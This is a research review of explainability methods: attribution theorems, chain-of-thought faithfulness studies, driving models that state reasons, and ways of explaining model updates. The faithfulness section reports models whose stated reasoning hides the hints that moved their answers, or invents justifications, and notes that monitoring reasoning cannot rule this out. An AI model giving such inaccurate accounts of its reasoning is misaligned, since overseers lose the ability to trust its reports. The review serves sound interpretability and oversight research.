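Information about stability fixes the problem with the gradient in the same way. Suppose an engineer has established that the gradient of the braking model cannot change by more than β per unit of x. After a step of size h, the output must then lie within βh²/2 of the value that the gradient predicts. If β is 2 and the gradient at 0.5 is 1, the pressure at 0.6 must lie between 0.59 and 0.61. For g, the smallest valid β is 9,000, and the same formula gives a margin of 45 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Anyone who receives both the gradient and β can see that the gradient of g is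 useless for predicting the output at 0.6, which they could not tell from the gradient alone.

The theorems cover only tabular data, leaving images and text for later work. They also require certainty, so a function counts as possible even if training is very unlikely to produce it. Real networks may be smoother than g, but adversarial examples exploit sharp changes much like those in g, so an engineer has to measure a detector's smoothness before relying on it.

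Blair Bilodeau and colleagues had already reached a related conclusion in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). They consider attributions that are complete (the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores). SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. For moderately rich classes of models, someone who uses such scores to answer a question like "Will the output rise if this feature rises?" may do no better than guessing at random, because the total change from baseline to input puts almost no constraint on how the model behaves close to the input. Günther and colleagues extend this negative conclusion to anchors and counterfactuals, which do not produce scores. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding on the question first and then querying the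 model directly, which for the brakes means running the model at 0.51.

### Whether stated reasoning reveals what moved the answer

None of these theorems covers stated reasoning, so the evidence about it comes from experiments. Most of these experiments follow a design that Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as a professor's opinion that the answer is A, and look for cases where the model switches to A. The hint evidently changed the answer in those cases, so the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

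Early results were poor. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) marked the correct option with a black square in a set of worked examples, then put a square beside a possibly wrong option in the real question. The best ordinary model mentioned the square 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for models trained to reason at length before answering.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* made the problem widely known in April 2025. The company tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and reported that Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where Claude used it, and R1's in 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* gives lower rates of 20% and 29% for potentially harmful prompts, and adds that the models mentioned hints less often as the questions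 became harder.

That last finding seems to conflict with other evidence. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well, as it presumably would on hard questions. Both findings may be right, because a hint supplies the answer and the model no longer needs to reason, even when the question is hard. Anthropic's researchers limit their conclusion to settings where the task does not require reasoning.

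In newer results, how often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on whether one reads their thinking text or their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint only in its thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves about 32% in both. The thinking text therefore contained an acknowledgement in almost 88% of cases, and the answer in about a third. These figures don't establish that models have become more candid since Anthropic's study, because the models and hints were different. Such details matter, as the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) indicates.

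The difference between disclosure rates of 25% and 88% matters a great deal to anyone who monitors this text, including developers of software agents. Suppose hints decide 10% of a model's answers and its reasoning never mentions a hint that played no part. At a disclosure rate of 25%, the reasoning mentions no hint in 97.5 of every 100 answers, and a hint decides 7.5 of those. The lack of a mention therefore lowers the probability that a hint decided the answer only from 10% to 7.7%. At 88%, the probability falls to about 1.3%. A mention is strong evidence in both cases. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion in its paper's abstract, that monitoring is a promising way to notice undesired behaviour but cannot rule it out.

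A model can also falsely explain an output that its reasoning caused. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one saying the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted him. The outputs followed the inserted sentences, but the models did not acknowledge this influence.

Evidence from inside the models is no more encouraging. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes of a model's internal activity, applied before it had written any reasoning, predicted whether it would use a hint. The probes were as accurate as a second language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In that study,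 the model invented a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which was visible in its circuits but not in its text.

The hint experiments face two objections. First, *Is chain-of-thought really not explainability?*, a 2026 reply to the critics, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account can leave out one cause and still describe the others accurately, so these experiments may measure completeness more than truth. Second, Anthropic has written in recent system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, that the test no longer works because its models have stopped using the hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this.

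### Driving models that state reasons

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces both text and a path for the vehicle. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one of the best known. This model writes a sentence linking a driving decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is on the crossing. A separate decoder then plans a path of 64 points covering about six seconds. The decoder receives both the sentence and the model's internal representation of the images and the car's recent motion, so information from the cameras can reach the path through the sentence or bypass it.

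The model first learns to write explanations from examples about human drivers. To make these examples, human annotators and a language model examined recordings of human driving and wrote down why the driver probably acted, citing only what was visible beforehand. NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to align the model's text with the path it predicts. A simple program identifies the manoeuvre in the path, compares it with the one in the text, and gives a reward of 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA reports that this training stage improved consistency between text and path by 37%. Learning to write reasons also improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's path, compared with 0.99 metres for a version that produced only paths.

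Neither result shows that the reasoning causes the path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chooses its action. They prove that a faithful model must produce consistent text and paths. They also note that a model with consistent text and paths may not be faithful, because it can choose its path from the images and write a matching sentence. The test for faithfulness is to replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's reasoning and see whether the car turns right.

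Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind on four models. They let each model write its reasoning, edited the text, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Any edit might disturb the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

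effect of an edit = (distance between new and original path) − (the same distance after a paraphrase).

For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. They also counted how often an unedited path ended on the side the text had indicated.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Movement with cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
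|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Under 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated decision, but rewriting that decision moved the path only a tenth as far as blanking the cameras did, so the images probably determined both the text and the path. Alpamayo-1.5 showed almost the opposite pattern. Rewriting the decision affected its path more than it affected the other models' paths, at about a fifth of the camera effect, but its stated direction was no better than a coin toss at predicting where it went. AutoVLA would therefore pass a check for consistency between text and path and Alpamayo-1.5 would fail it, even though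 Alpamayo-1.5 would rank higher on a test of whether the text affects the path.

The coin-toss result may understate how often the Alpamayo models do what they say, because many of the manoeuvres they describe are nudges within a lane, and on a bend the road can carry the endpoint to the other side. The result also doesn't settle whether NVIDIA's consistency reward works. According to Manalu and colleagues, the Alpamayo-R1 they tested was not trained with reinforcement learning, unlike the version behind NVIDIA's 37% figure. Alpamayo-1.5 was, but it still went the stated way in fewer than half of the cases.

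Manalu and colleagues also used an image editor to erase the object that a model had given as its reason. The new reasoning never cited the missing object, so the text does respond to the scene, but the path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated plan from nudging right to nudging left and drove almost the same path. In another single-scene test, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced the model's reasoning with instructions that contradicted each other, and its path did not change at all. Manalu's average over hundreds of scenes is better evidence that the words have some effect, but a safety engineer would want to know in which scenes they have none.

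Training can make a driving model's text agree with its path more often. Foutter and colleagues trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links, such as whether the scene description matches the images and whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre, and then rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On German roads that were not in the training data, all five links held in 61% of cases, against 43% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths, but average path error rose from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and graded these results, so the gain may partly reflect Gemini's biases. The researchers also inserted hazards such as falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded accordingly in 7.6% of the scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, although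 the difference is only about two scenes.

### Models that need no separate explanation

An engineer could hide the images from the decoder so that the path depended on the text alone. Nobody would then need to test whether the reasoning caused the path. But the car would drive badly, because a sentence about slowing for a cyclist doesn't describe the shape of the lane in enough detail to place 64 points on the road.

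Rudin argued in 2019 for avoiding such repairs by using readable models from the start. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the model everywhere could replace it. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it usually cannot tell where. She also doubts that readable models are much less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age or income. Günther and colleagues' theorems strengthen her case. They show that local explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple, such as a shallow tree, but an engineer could often read such a model directly.

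The usual reply is that performance would suffer, as McDermid and colleagues warn. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts most of Rudin's criticism but argues that Rudin wrote when people could still choose between a readable model and an opaque one, and that a decision tree cannot replace a large language model. Leonelli proposes using a language model to read the documents in a case and a Bayesian network to do the reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of explicit probabilities that experts can inspect. The translation between the two remains unsolved, and if the language model misreads a document, the network's reasoning will be based on that mistake, even though experts can inspect it.

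Madsen and colleagues challenge the assumption that readable structure must reduce a model's performance. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has a layer just before its output that represents the text in terms of more than 33,000 named concepts, plus a channel for anything those concepts do not cover. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, so the explanation at that point is part of the computation. The layer contains 4% of the model's parameters, and in their experiments its overhead did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

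This is good evidence against a steep trade-off for language models of that size, but the comparison does not include the most capable models. The explanation is also exact only from the concept layer onward, because an ordinary network computes the concepts themselves. A stop-sign detector built this way could show that the concept "stop sign" made the car brake for the advertising board, but the engineer would still have to find out why a red logo had activated that concept.

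## Explaining what changed between two versions of a model

Suppose the engineer corrects the mislabelled photographs of shop fronts and retrains the stop-sign detector, replacing version A with version B. A car using B now drives past the advertising board. The methods described so far can explain why it does, but they cannot show whether the new labels made the difference or what else has changed, because they explain B without comparing it with A.

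In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) call this problem underdetermination. If a heat map for B highlights the outline of a real stop sign, it doesn't show whether B's reliance on the outline is new or A relied on it just as much. They argue that an explanation of a change needs as inputs the old model, the new model and the intervention that turned one into the other. It should also account for a measured change in behaviour, such as a fall in false reports of stop signs.

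### Same output, different reliance

The simplest comparison is delta attribution, which is the attribution under B minus the attribution under A for the same input, baseline and class:

Δφᵢ(x) = φᵢ(B, x) − φᵢ(A, x).

Suppose a car computes a braking score from the strengths of a radar signal, x₁, and a camera signal, x₂. Version A uses 2x₁ + x₂, and version B uses 0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. Both signals equal 1, and the baseline for each is 0. In a linear model, Shapley values, integrated gradients and resetting one feature at a time to its baseline all give a feature the same attribution, which is its weight times its difference from the baseline.

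| | Radar, x₁ | Camera, x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Version B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Delta attribution | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

The output is the same, but half of it has moved from the radar to the camera. The two versions give equal scores whenever the signals are equal, so a test set in which the sensors always agree would show no difference. If fog blinds the camera, so that x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, A gives 2 and B gives 0.5. A car that brakes at scores above 1.5 would then brake with A but not with B. The delta attribution showed this risk at an input where both versions gave the same score, which was possible because the models are linear. For a neural network, the shift would only suggest a hypothesis, and the engineer would have to test it by running both versions in fog.

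The conditions in the definition prevent false alarms. If the engineer measured A from a baseline of 0.5 for each signal, its attributions would be (1, 0.5) instead of (2, 1), and subtracting one set from the other would suggest that A had changed when it had not. The explanations must also be for the same class. If A reports a stop sign and B reports a billboard, an engineer who explained each version's own answer would be comparing the reasons for two different outputs.

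### An audit of 45 updates

In *Delta-Audit*, Hemmat and Fatemi (2025) computed delta attributions for 45 pairs of models. The pairs came from five families (logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, gradient boosting and nearest neighbours), with three pairs of settings for each family, on three small datasets: 569 breast tumours, 178 wines and 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They computed the attributions by replacing one feature at a time with a typical value from the training data, and always explained the class that B predicted.

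They then checked the attributions against the models' behaviour in two ways. The first compares the sum of the attribution changes with the change in output. In the braking example both are zero, so the error is zero. The second, which they call coupling, is the correlation across test inputs between the total size of the attribution change and the size of the output change.

Some substantive updates did very well on the second check. For example, the coupling was 0.998 when a support vector machine switched from a polynomial formula to a radial one for measuring the similarity of two tumours. Five updates considered cosmetic had an error of exactly zero on the first check and kept the same ten most important features.

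Those five controls are an easier test than they look, because A and B were effectively the same model in each. Three of them change only the procedure that searches for a data point's nearest neighbours, which should find the same neighbours either way. Another switches a support vector machine between two formulas that give the same value when the data are standardised, as they were here. The last changes how many features a random forest considers at each split, from the square root of the total number to its base-2 logarithm, but both round down to 3 for the 13 features in the wine data. The controls therefore show that the software does not report differences between equivalent models, but not that it can recognise a small and harmless change in a real update.

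The figure of 0.998 was also the best of the 45. The averages are much lower outside random forests.

| Family | Average coupling |
|---|---|
| Random forests | 0.81 |
| Support vector machines | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.39 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.17 |

A high coupling is not obviously desirable. In the braking example, the attributions change a lot while the output stays the same. Delta attribution is supposed to reveal this situation, but a set of such inputs would lower the coupling. A low value may therefore mean that the update has a hidden effect or that the attributions are noisy. A high value doesn't mean that anything important happened, since the switch between two equivalent formulas scored 0.96 on the wine data.

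Hemmat and Fatemi suggest investigating any update with low coupling and a medium or large change in attributions, which seems sensible. They also suggest treating an update as safe to deploy if the attributions barely change. That is harder to accept, because they compare the versions on at most 256 test inputs, and B would keep any fault that A had.

The study used small classical models and did not test the most common kinds of update. Each pair of models differs in its settings but shares the same training data, whereas companies usually retrain a model because they have new data. The researchers also fixed the random seed, so they cannot say how much attributions change when someone simply trains the same model again. Their results suggest that this change could matter. Most engineers would expect increasing a forest from 100 trees to 300 to make little difference, but on the tumour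 data it changed the attributions by 38.8 on the researchers' scale, about half the change of 78.6 from limiting the depth of its trees to five. The largest input had 64 features, far fewer than a frame from the car's camera. Hemmat and Fatemi say that images, text and language models may need different attribution methods.

### Finding the inputs whose treatment changed

An engineer with a million recorded frames has to decide which ones to use to compare versions A and B. In *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations*, Artelt, Hinder and colleagues (2021) take inputs that both versions classify correctly, find a counterfactual for each version and compare the two. They prefer this to the more obvious choice of inputs on which the versions disagree, because a small update may produce few disagreements and two versions can agree for different reasons.

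In the braking example, the closest input at which the score falls to 1.5 is (0.40, 0.70) for version A and (0.88, 0.42) for version B. A would stop braking mainly because of a weaker radar signal, and B mainly because of a weaker camera signal. The angle between the two changes is 52 degrees. Artelt and colleagues prove that for linear models this angle equals the angle between the two sets of weights, so a pair of counterfactuals at one input measures how differently the versions weigh the features at every input.

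The method ranks inputs by how much their two counterfactuals differ, to identify those most worth examining. Finding the closest counterfactuals is slow for complex models, so in practice the method compares gradients and ranks inputs higher when the two gradients point in different directions. In a test on smartphone data from people walking and climbing stairs, the 500 highest-ranked samples, about a third of the test set, showed the same pattern of changes as the full set with much less noise.

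The shortcut can raise false alarms. The braking functions f and g in the previous section are almost identical, but their gradients at x = 0.5 point in opposite directions, so the shortcut would give x = 0.5 the highest possible rank.

In their most useful example, Artelt and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit applicants aged 35 or under, then refitted it on applicants of all ages. Counterfactuals for the new version showed that several rejected applicants would have been accepted if they had asked for more money. No bank would want that rule, and overall accuracy would not have exposed it. They then turned their requirements for individual explanations into extra labelled examples and refitted the tree, and the problem almost disappeared. In another test, they fitted a model of Boston house prices to areas with little nitric oxide pollution, then refitted it with the more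 polluted areas. Pollution was almost the only feature whose role in the counterfactuals changed. This is reassuring but expected, since the data had been split by pollution. They did not test whether these comparisons help people understand an update.

### Models that never stop learning

Some models update after every example, so they have no clear versions to compare. A model that forecasts electricity prices might update this way for years. An engineer could periodically recompute permutation importance on a stored data set, but each calculation would take a lot of computation and the scores would soon be out of date.

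Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, keep a running score for each feature instead. When a new example arrives, the current model makes a prediction and the program records its error. The program then replaces one feature's value with a value from an earlier example, runs the model again and records the new error. The increase in error, λₜ, is a rough estimate of that feature's importance at time t. A single estimate is very noisy, so the program moves the running score only slightly towards it:

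φₜ = (1 − α)φₜ₋₁ + αλₜ.

If the old score is 0.20, the new estimate is 0.50 and α is 0.01, the new score is 0.203. A smaller α gives steadier scores that react more slowly. Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. After a sudden change, the total weight of the earlier estimates halves after 69 examples when α is 0.01, and after 693 when α is 0.001. The scores therefore always describe a blend of the current model and its recent predecessors.

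To test the method, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial records of people and switched the labelling function after the first 10,000. The first function used salary and age, and the second used education and age. The model was a random forest that adapts as data arrive. Soon after the switch, the importance score for salary fell and the score for education rose, closely matching scores that the researchers recalculated at intervals. The forest also relied on commission, which neither function used. In these data, commission depends on salary, so the forest could use it as a partial substitute. The scores correctly described which features the model relied on, and these differed from the features in the rule that produced the labels.

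The researchers also ran iPFI on real electricity data, where feature importance shifted without any visible change in the model's performance. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) explain in *iSAGE* that this happened because one of the price features had no values in roughly the first 20,000 observations. Anyone monitoring only accuracy would have missed that the model had begun to depend on a new source of information.

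iSAGE uses the same smoothing rule but a different estimate of importance. It reveals the features to the model one at a time, in random order, and records how much each one reduces the error. This makes the scores approximate Shapley values, and they add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average. The sum in iPFI has no such meaning. Muschalik and colleagues compared iSAGE with recalculating the scores on the latest 1,000 examples, using artificial data whose labelling function changed often. The mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for recalculation, even though recalculation ran the model 20 times as often. After a change, the window of 1,000 examples still contains many that follow the old rule, and the new model gets these wrong. Recalculation did sometimes reach the correct scores sooner.

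A feature's measured importance also depends on how the program removes it. When iSAGE replaced commission with values drawn without regard to salary, commission appeared important. When it used only values plausible for the person's salary, the importance almost vanished. The first result shows that the model uses commission, and the second shows that commission adds little information once salary is known. An engineer who switched from one method to the other between two audits would see a large change in commission's importance even if the model had stayed the same.

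Both methods need the correct answer for every example, which limits their use in safety. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and the developers of a self-driving car may never find out whether an object was a stop sign. The methods work better when a model's task is to reproduce its input, because the input is then the correct answer. Muschalik and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the pressure readings from a simulated water system. When a sensor failed, iSAGE assigned it so much of the network's error that the faulty sensor was easy to identify.

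### Comparing networks from the inside

A language model may process thousands of words before it answers, and fine-tuning can change it in ways that are hard to see in scores for individual words. Researchers therefore also compare the internal activity of the two versions, a practice called model diffing. They run the same text through both versions and compare the numbers each layer produces.

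Simple comparisons of these numbers can be misleading. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained separate copies of Google's small Gemma 3 1B model on logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. He measured the cosine similarity between each copy's activity and the original's, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. He then repeated the measurement after passing the activity through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept. The table gives the results for the copy trained on 2,000 examples of logical inference.

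| Layer | Similarity of raw activity | Similarity of dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (early) | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 (middle) | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 (late) | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The two columns are compatible. At a similarity of 0.96, the new activity can still have a component at right angles to the original that is 28% as long as the new activity. Each feature also switches on only above a threshold, so a small shift can turn it off completely. Engineers should therefore not take a high raw similarity as evidence that an update changed little, or that a probe built for the old version will still work.

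Chopra's account of which concepts changed is weaker. He reports that fine-tuning disrupts features unrelated to the task, and that after training on logic, 40% of the disrupted features in the late layer (four of ten) concerned computer code. He also calls training a model to refuse harmful requests unusual because it disrupted 30 features in the early layer and only 10 in the late one. But he examined ten features for each unusual direction of change, so these totals reflect three directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. The study covers one small model and does not test whether the disrupted features affected its answers.

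Other researchers have tried to identify what a model learned without seeing its training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model and its original, and averaged the difference in activity at each of the first five tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. They translated these averages into words, which for a model trained on the baking facts included "culinary". When they added the averages to that model's activity as it wrote, it began to insert recipes into its answers to unrelated questions.

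An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also put five prompts to both versions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models, even though the texts had nothing to do with what the models had learned. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

However, the traces seem to be specific to narrow training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after the broad fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chat assistant. They think narrow training causes a kind of overfitting, in which the model learns to predict the same subject everywhere. Removing the averaged difference from three models made all three worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and two better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data also removed most of the trace. Once half of the data was ordinary text, the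 agent's average grade was no higher than the grade for naming the general subject. Mixing also made one model learn the false facts less well, but the other two lost much less. A developer who mixes data, whether for ordinary reasons or to hide something, could therefore change what a model states as fact and leave little for this method to find.

A crosscoder can show more precisely what changed. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on both versions at once, so each feature has one vector in A and another in B. If a and b are the lengths of those vectors, the ratio a/(a + b) is 0.5 for a feature that both versions use equally and close to 0 for one that only B uses. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with further-trained versions of it, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends them to models from different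 developers, such as Llama and Qwen. This could help a company that switches from one supplier's model to another's.

Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss small updates because training rewards them for reconstructing all of the activity, and a rare new feature contributes very little to that. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a second training goal of predicting the difference between the two versions using only features that are not reserved for what the versions share. In all ten narrowly trained models tested, this method found at least one feature that changed the relevant behaviour when strengthened or weakened. The best earlier crosscoder did so in six.

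One of the ten models had learned the false claim that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. The original model, which had correctly rejected the claim, began to endorse it when the researchers strengthened the feature. This shows that the feature can cause the behaviour, which makes it much better evidence than a list of words associated with the feature. As a control, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a Llama model. Every ratio in the part of the dictionary meant for differences fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not find changes where there were none. A harder control would compare two models that differ only in harmless ways.

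### Was it the update that did it?

Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on bad medical advice and measured how often it recommended urgent care in response to 93 descriptions of emergencies. The original model did so in 29% of cases. After fine-tuning, the rate fell by 8.6 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). As a control, they trained another model in the same way on correct medical advice, and its rate did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the bad advice caused the fall, rather than medical fine-tuning in general.

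The paper then uses several methods to explain the change. For one prompt, an attribution for the new model alone gave the highest score to "headache". The delta attribution showed that the score for "mild" had risen most, which suggests that the new model gives more weight to words that play down a symptom. "Mild" again had the largest rise when the fine-tuning was repeated with other random seeds. The paper acknowledges that this result is only a correlation.

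For stronger evidence, they compared the versions layer by layer and found the largest difference in the third layer from the end. They then copied the original model's activity at that layer into the new model as it generated text, which raised the new model's rate of urgent-care recommendations by 11.8 points. Copying in the opposite direction lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, while copying activity from an early layer into the new model had no significant effect. The late layer therefore carries at least part of the change.

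One could object that the fall in urgent-care advice was reason enough to reject the update, even without an explanation. Ciaperoni and colleagues reply that tests only show what has changed, so a model may pass an audit and then fail after a minor update, and that developers need to know the cause to make a targeted repair. Their reply is convincing about repair but less so about prediction, because they did not use their explanation to forecast a failure that nobody had yet observed. An explanation of the change also cannot show that the original model was acceptable. In this case, the original model recommended urgent care in only 29% of emergencies, so it was a poor source of medical advice even before fine-tuning.

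## How long an explanation stays true

Suppose a car's software brakes whenever the gap to the vehicle ahead falls below 20 metres. The car brakes at 18 metres, and an engineer correctly explains that it would not have braked at 22. A month later, an update raises the threshold to 25 metres. The car now brakes at 22, so the explanation is false of the updated software, although it is still true of the original decision. An accident investigator can still use it, but a driver can no longer use it to predict when the car will brake.

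A less precise explanation of the same decision often stays true for longer. "It would not have braked at 30 metres" is true of both versions, but it gives a vaguer idea of where braking begins.

### Counterfactuals after retraining

It is easy to check whether a counterfactual explanation is still true, because anyone with access to the new model can run the altered input through it. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, did this on a large scale. They trained small neural networks on data about breast tumours, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity loans. For inputs that a network had classified unfavourably, they generated counterfactuals that it classified favourably. They then tested every counterfactual on 200 changed versions of the network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The robustness of a counterfactual x′ to one kind of change, Q, is the probability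 that it keeps its favourable label:

R(x′) = Pr( f(x′) is favourable ), for a model f drawn at random from Q.

| Kind of change | Test predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Small random changes to the parameters | 0.95% |
| Deleting some training examples | 1.87% |
| Adding new training examples | 2.18% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| Wrong labels on some training examples | 3.69% |
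| Same data, different random starting point | 4.57% |
| Different network size | 4.69% |
| Resampled training data | 4.92% |

None of these changes altered more than 5% of predictions on average. Yet counterfactuals from the standard method, which looks for a favourable input close to the original, stayed valid only 52% to 68% of the time, depending on the data set. This is probably because the method puts its counterfactuals just past the boundary between the two labels, where a small shift in the boundary is most likely to change their label. In the braking example, 22 metres was risky because it was so close to 20.

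A counterfactual can fail even if the data doesn't change. On the tumour data, retraining from a different random starting point invalidated half of the standard counterfactuals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, attributes this to predictive multiplicity, in which randomised training can produce different models for the same task.

RobX is one of several methods that try to produce counterfactuals that last. It runs the current model on many slightly altered copies of a candidate and accepts the candidate only if the probability of the favourable label is high and steady across the copies. Otherwise, it moves the candidate towards a training example that passes the test. RobX's counterfactuals stayed valid at least 99.4% of the time for every data set and every kind of change, but they were further from the original input. On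 the loan data, the average change per feature, in units of each feature's typical spread, was 0.44 for the standard method, 0.96 for RobX's moderate setting and 1.37 for its strict one. An applicant who followed RobX's advice would therefore have to change two or three times as much. An engineer who wants to know where a model's decision switches would get a less precise answer, as with the 30-metre explanation.

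Some methods come with a guarantee, but it may not cover the update that actually happens. APΔS tests a counterfactual against more than a thousand small random changes to the network's parameters, then certifies with a stated confidence that it will survive nearly all changes of that size. On the tumour data, its counterfactuals stayed valid 94% of the time under such changes but only 11% of the time after retraining from a new starting point. The guarantee does not cover retraining, which can produce a network with very different parameters even if its predictions are almost the same. On the same data, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that the largest parameter change was at least 80 times greater after this kind of retraining than after a small incremental update.

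Another method, RNCE, also certifies its counterfactuals only against small parameter changes, but 98% to 99% of them stayed valid across all the changes tested. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to the way they retrained the networks and warn that other ways of retraining could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

A more direct method is to train several plausible future models and look for a counterfactual on which they agree. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lets the user set γ, the minimum average probability that the models must give the desired label. A higher γ requires more agreement. The method only helps if these models resemble the one the company eventually deploys. A bank may know what kind of update it is planning, but its customers usually don't.

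Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail when the model stays the same but the person's circumstances change. This may have happened to John, the loan applicant who passed 30 while he was raising his income. In simulations with a fixed classifier, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024, *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*) found that advice failed more often when trends in people's circumstances were stronger, even if it came from methods designed to be robust. They also prove that allowing for uncertainty about a person's present circumstances is not enough to prevent these failures. Their method does better by planning for when the person will act, but it needs a model of how circumstances will change.

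In a case like John's, the counterfactual may still be true. The model would still approve a 29-year-old with his new income, but John is no longer 29. Similarly, "The car would not have braked at 22 metres" may be true of an unchanged model on the dry road where it was computed, but a poor guide to what the car will do at 22 metres in fog.

### Attributions for a drifting fraud detector

Attributions don't make such definite predictions, so it is harder to tell when one has become false. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) tested how well attributions from an old fraud detector described the decisions of its replacements. The data were card transactions in chronological order, each with 376 features. Ozechi used the first 60%, about 354,000 transactions, for training and divided the rest into four windows of 59,054 each.

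Between 54% and 70% of the input features had a significantly different distribution in each later window. But Ozechi ran two tests for concept drift, a change in the relation between the features and fraud, and found no sign of it. In the first, a classifier trained to recognise fraud in the early data did not do significantly worse on the later data. In the second, a classifier trained to tell early transactions from late ones did no better when it was also given the fraud labels. It should have done better if the relation had changed.

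The detector was an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random values of random features. An unusual transaction tends to end up alone after a few splits, which gives it a high anomaly score. The explanation method, ExIFFI, follows a transaction down each tree and credits the feature used at each split. A split gets more weight if it separates the transaction from more of the others. For example, a split that takes the transaction from a group of 100 training transactions to a group of 5 has a weight of 100 ÷ 5 = 20.

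Ozechi kept one detector fixed and retrained others on later data. To test an explanation, he replaced its five highest-ranked features with their typical values from the training period and measured how much the anomaly score changed. The table shows how much the retrained detector's score changed when the five features came from its own explanation, the old detector's explanation, or a random draw.

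| Window | Retrained detector's explanation | Old detector's explanation | Random features | Old ÷ new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 0.72 |
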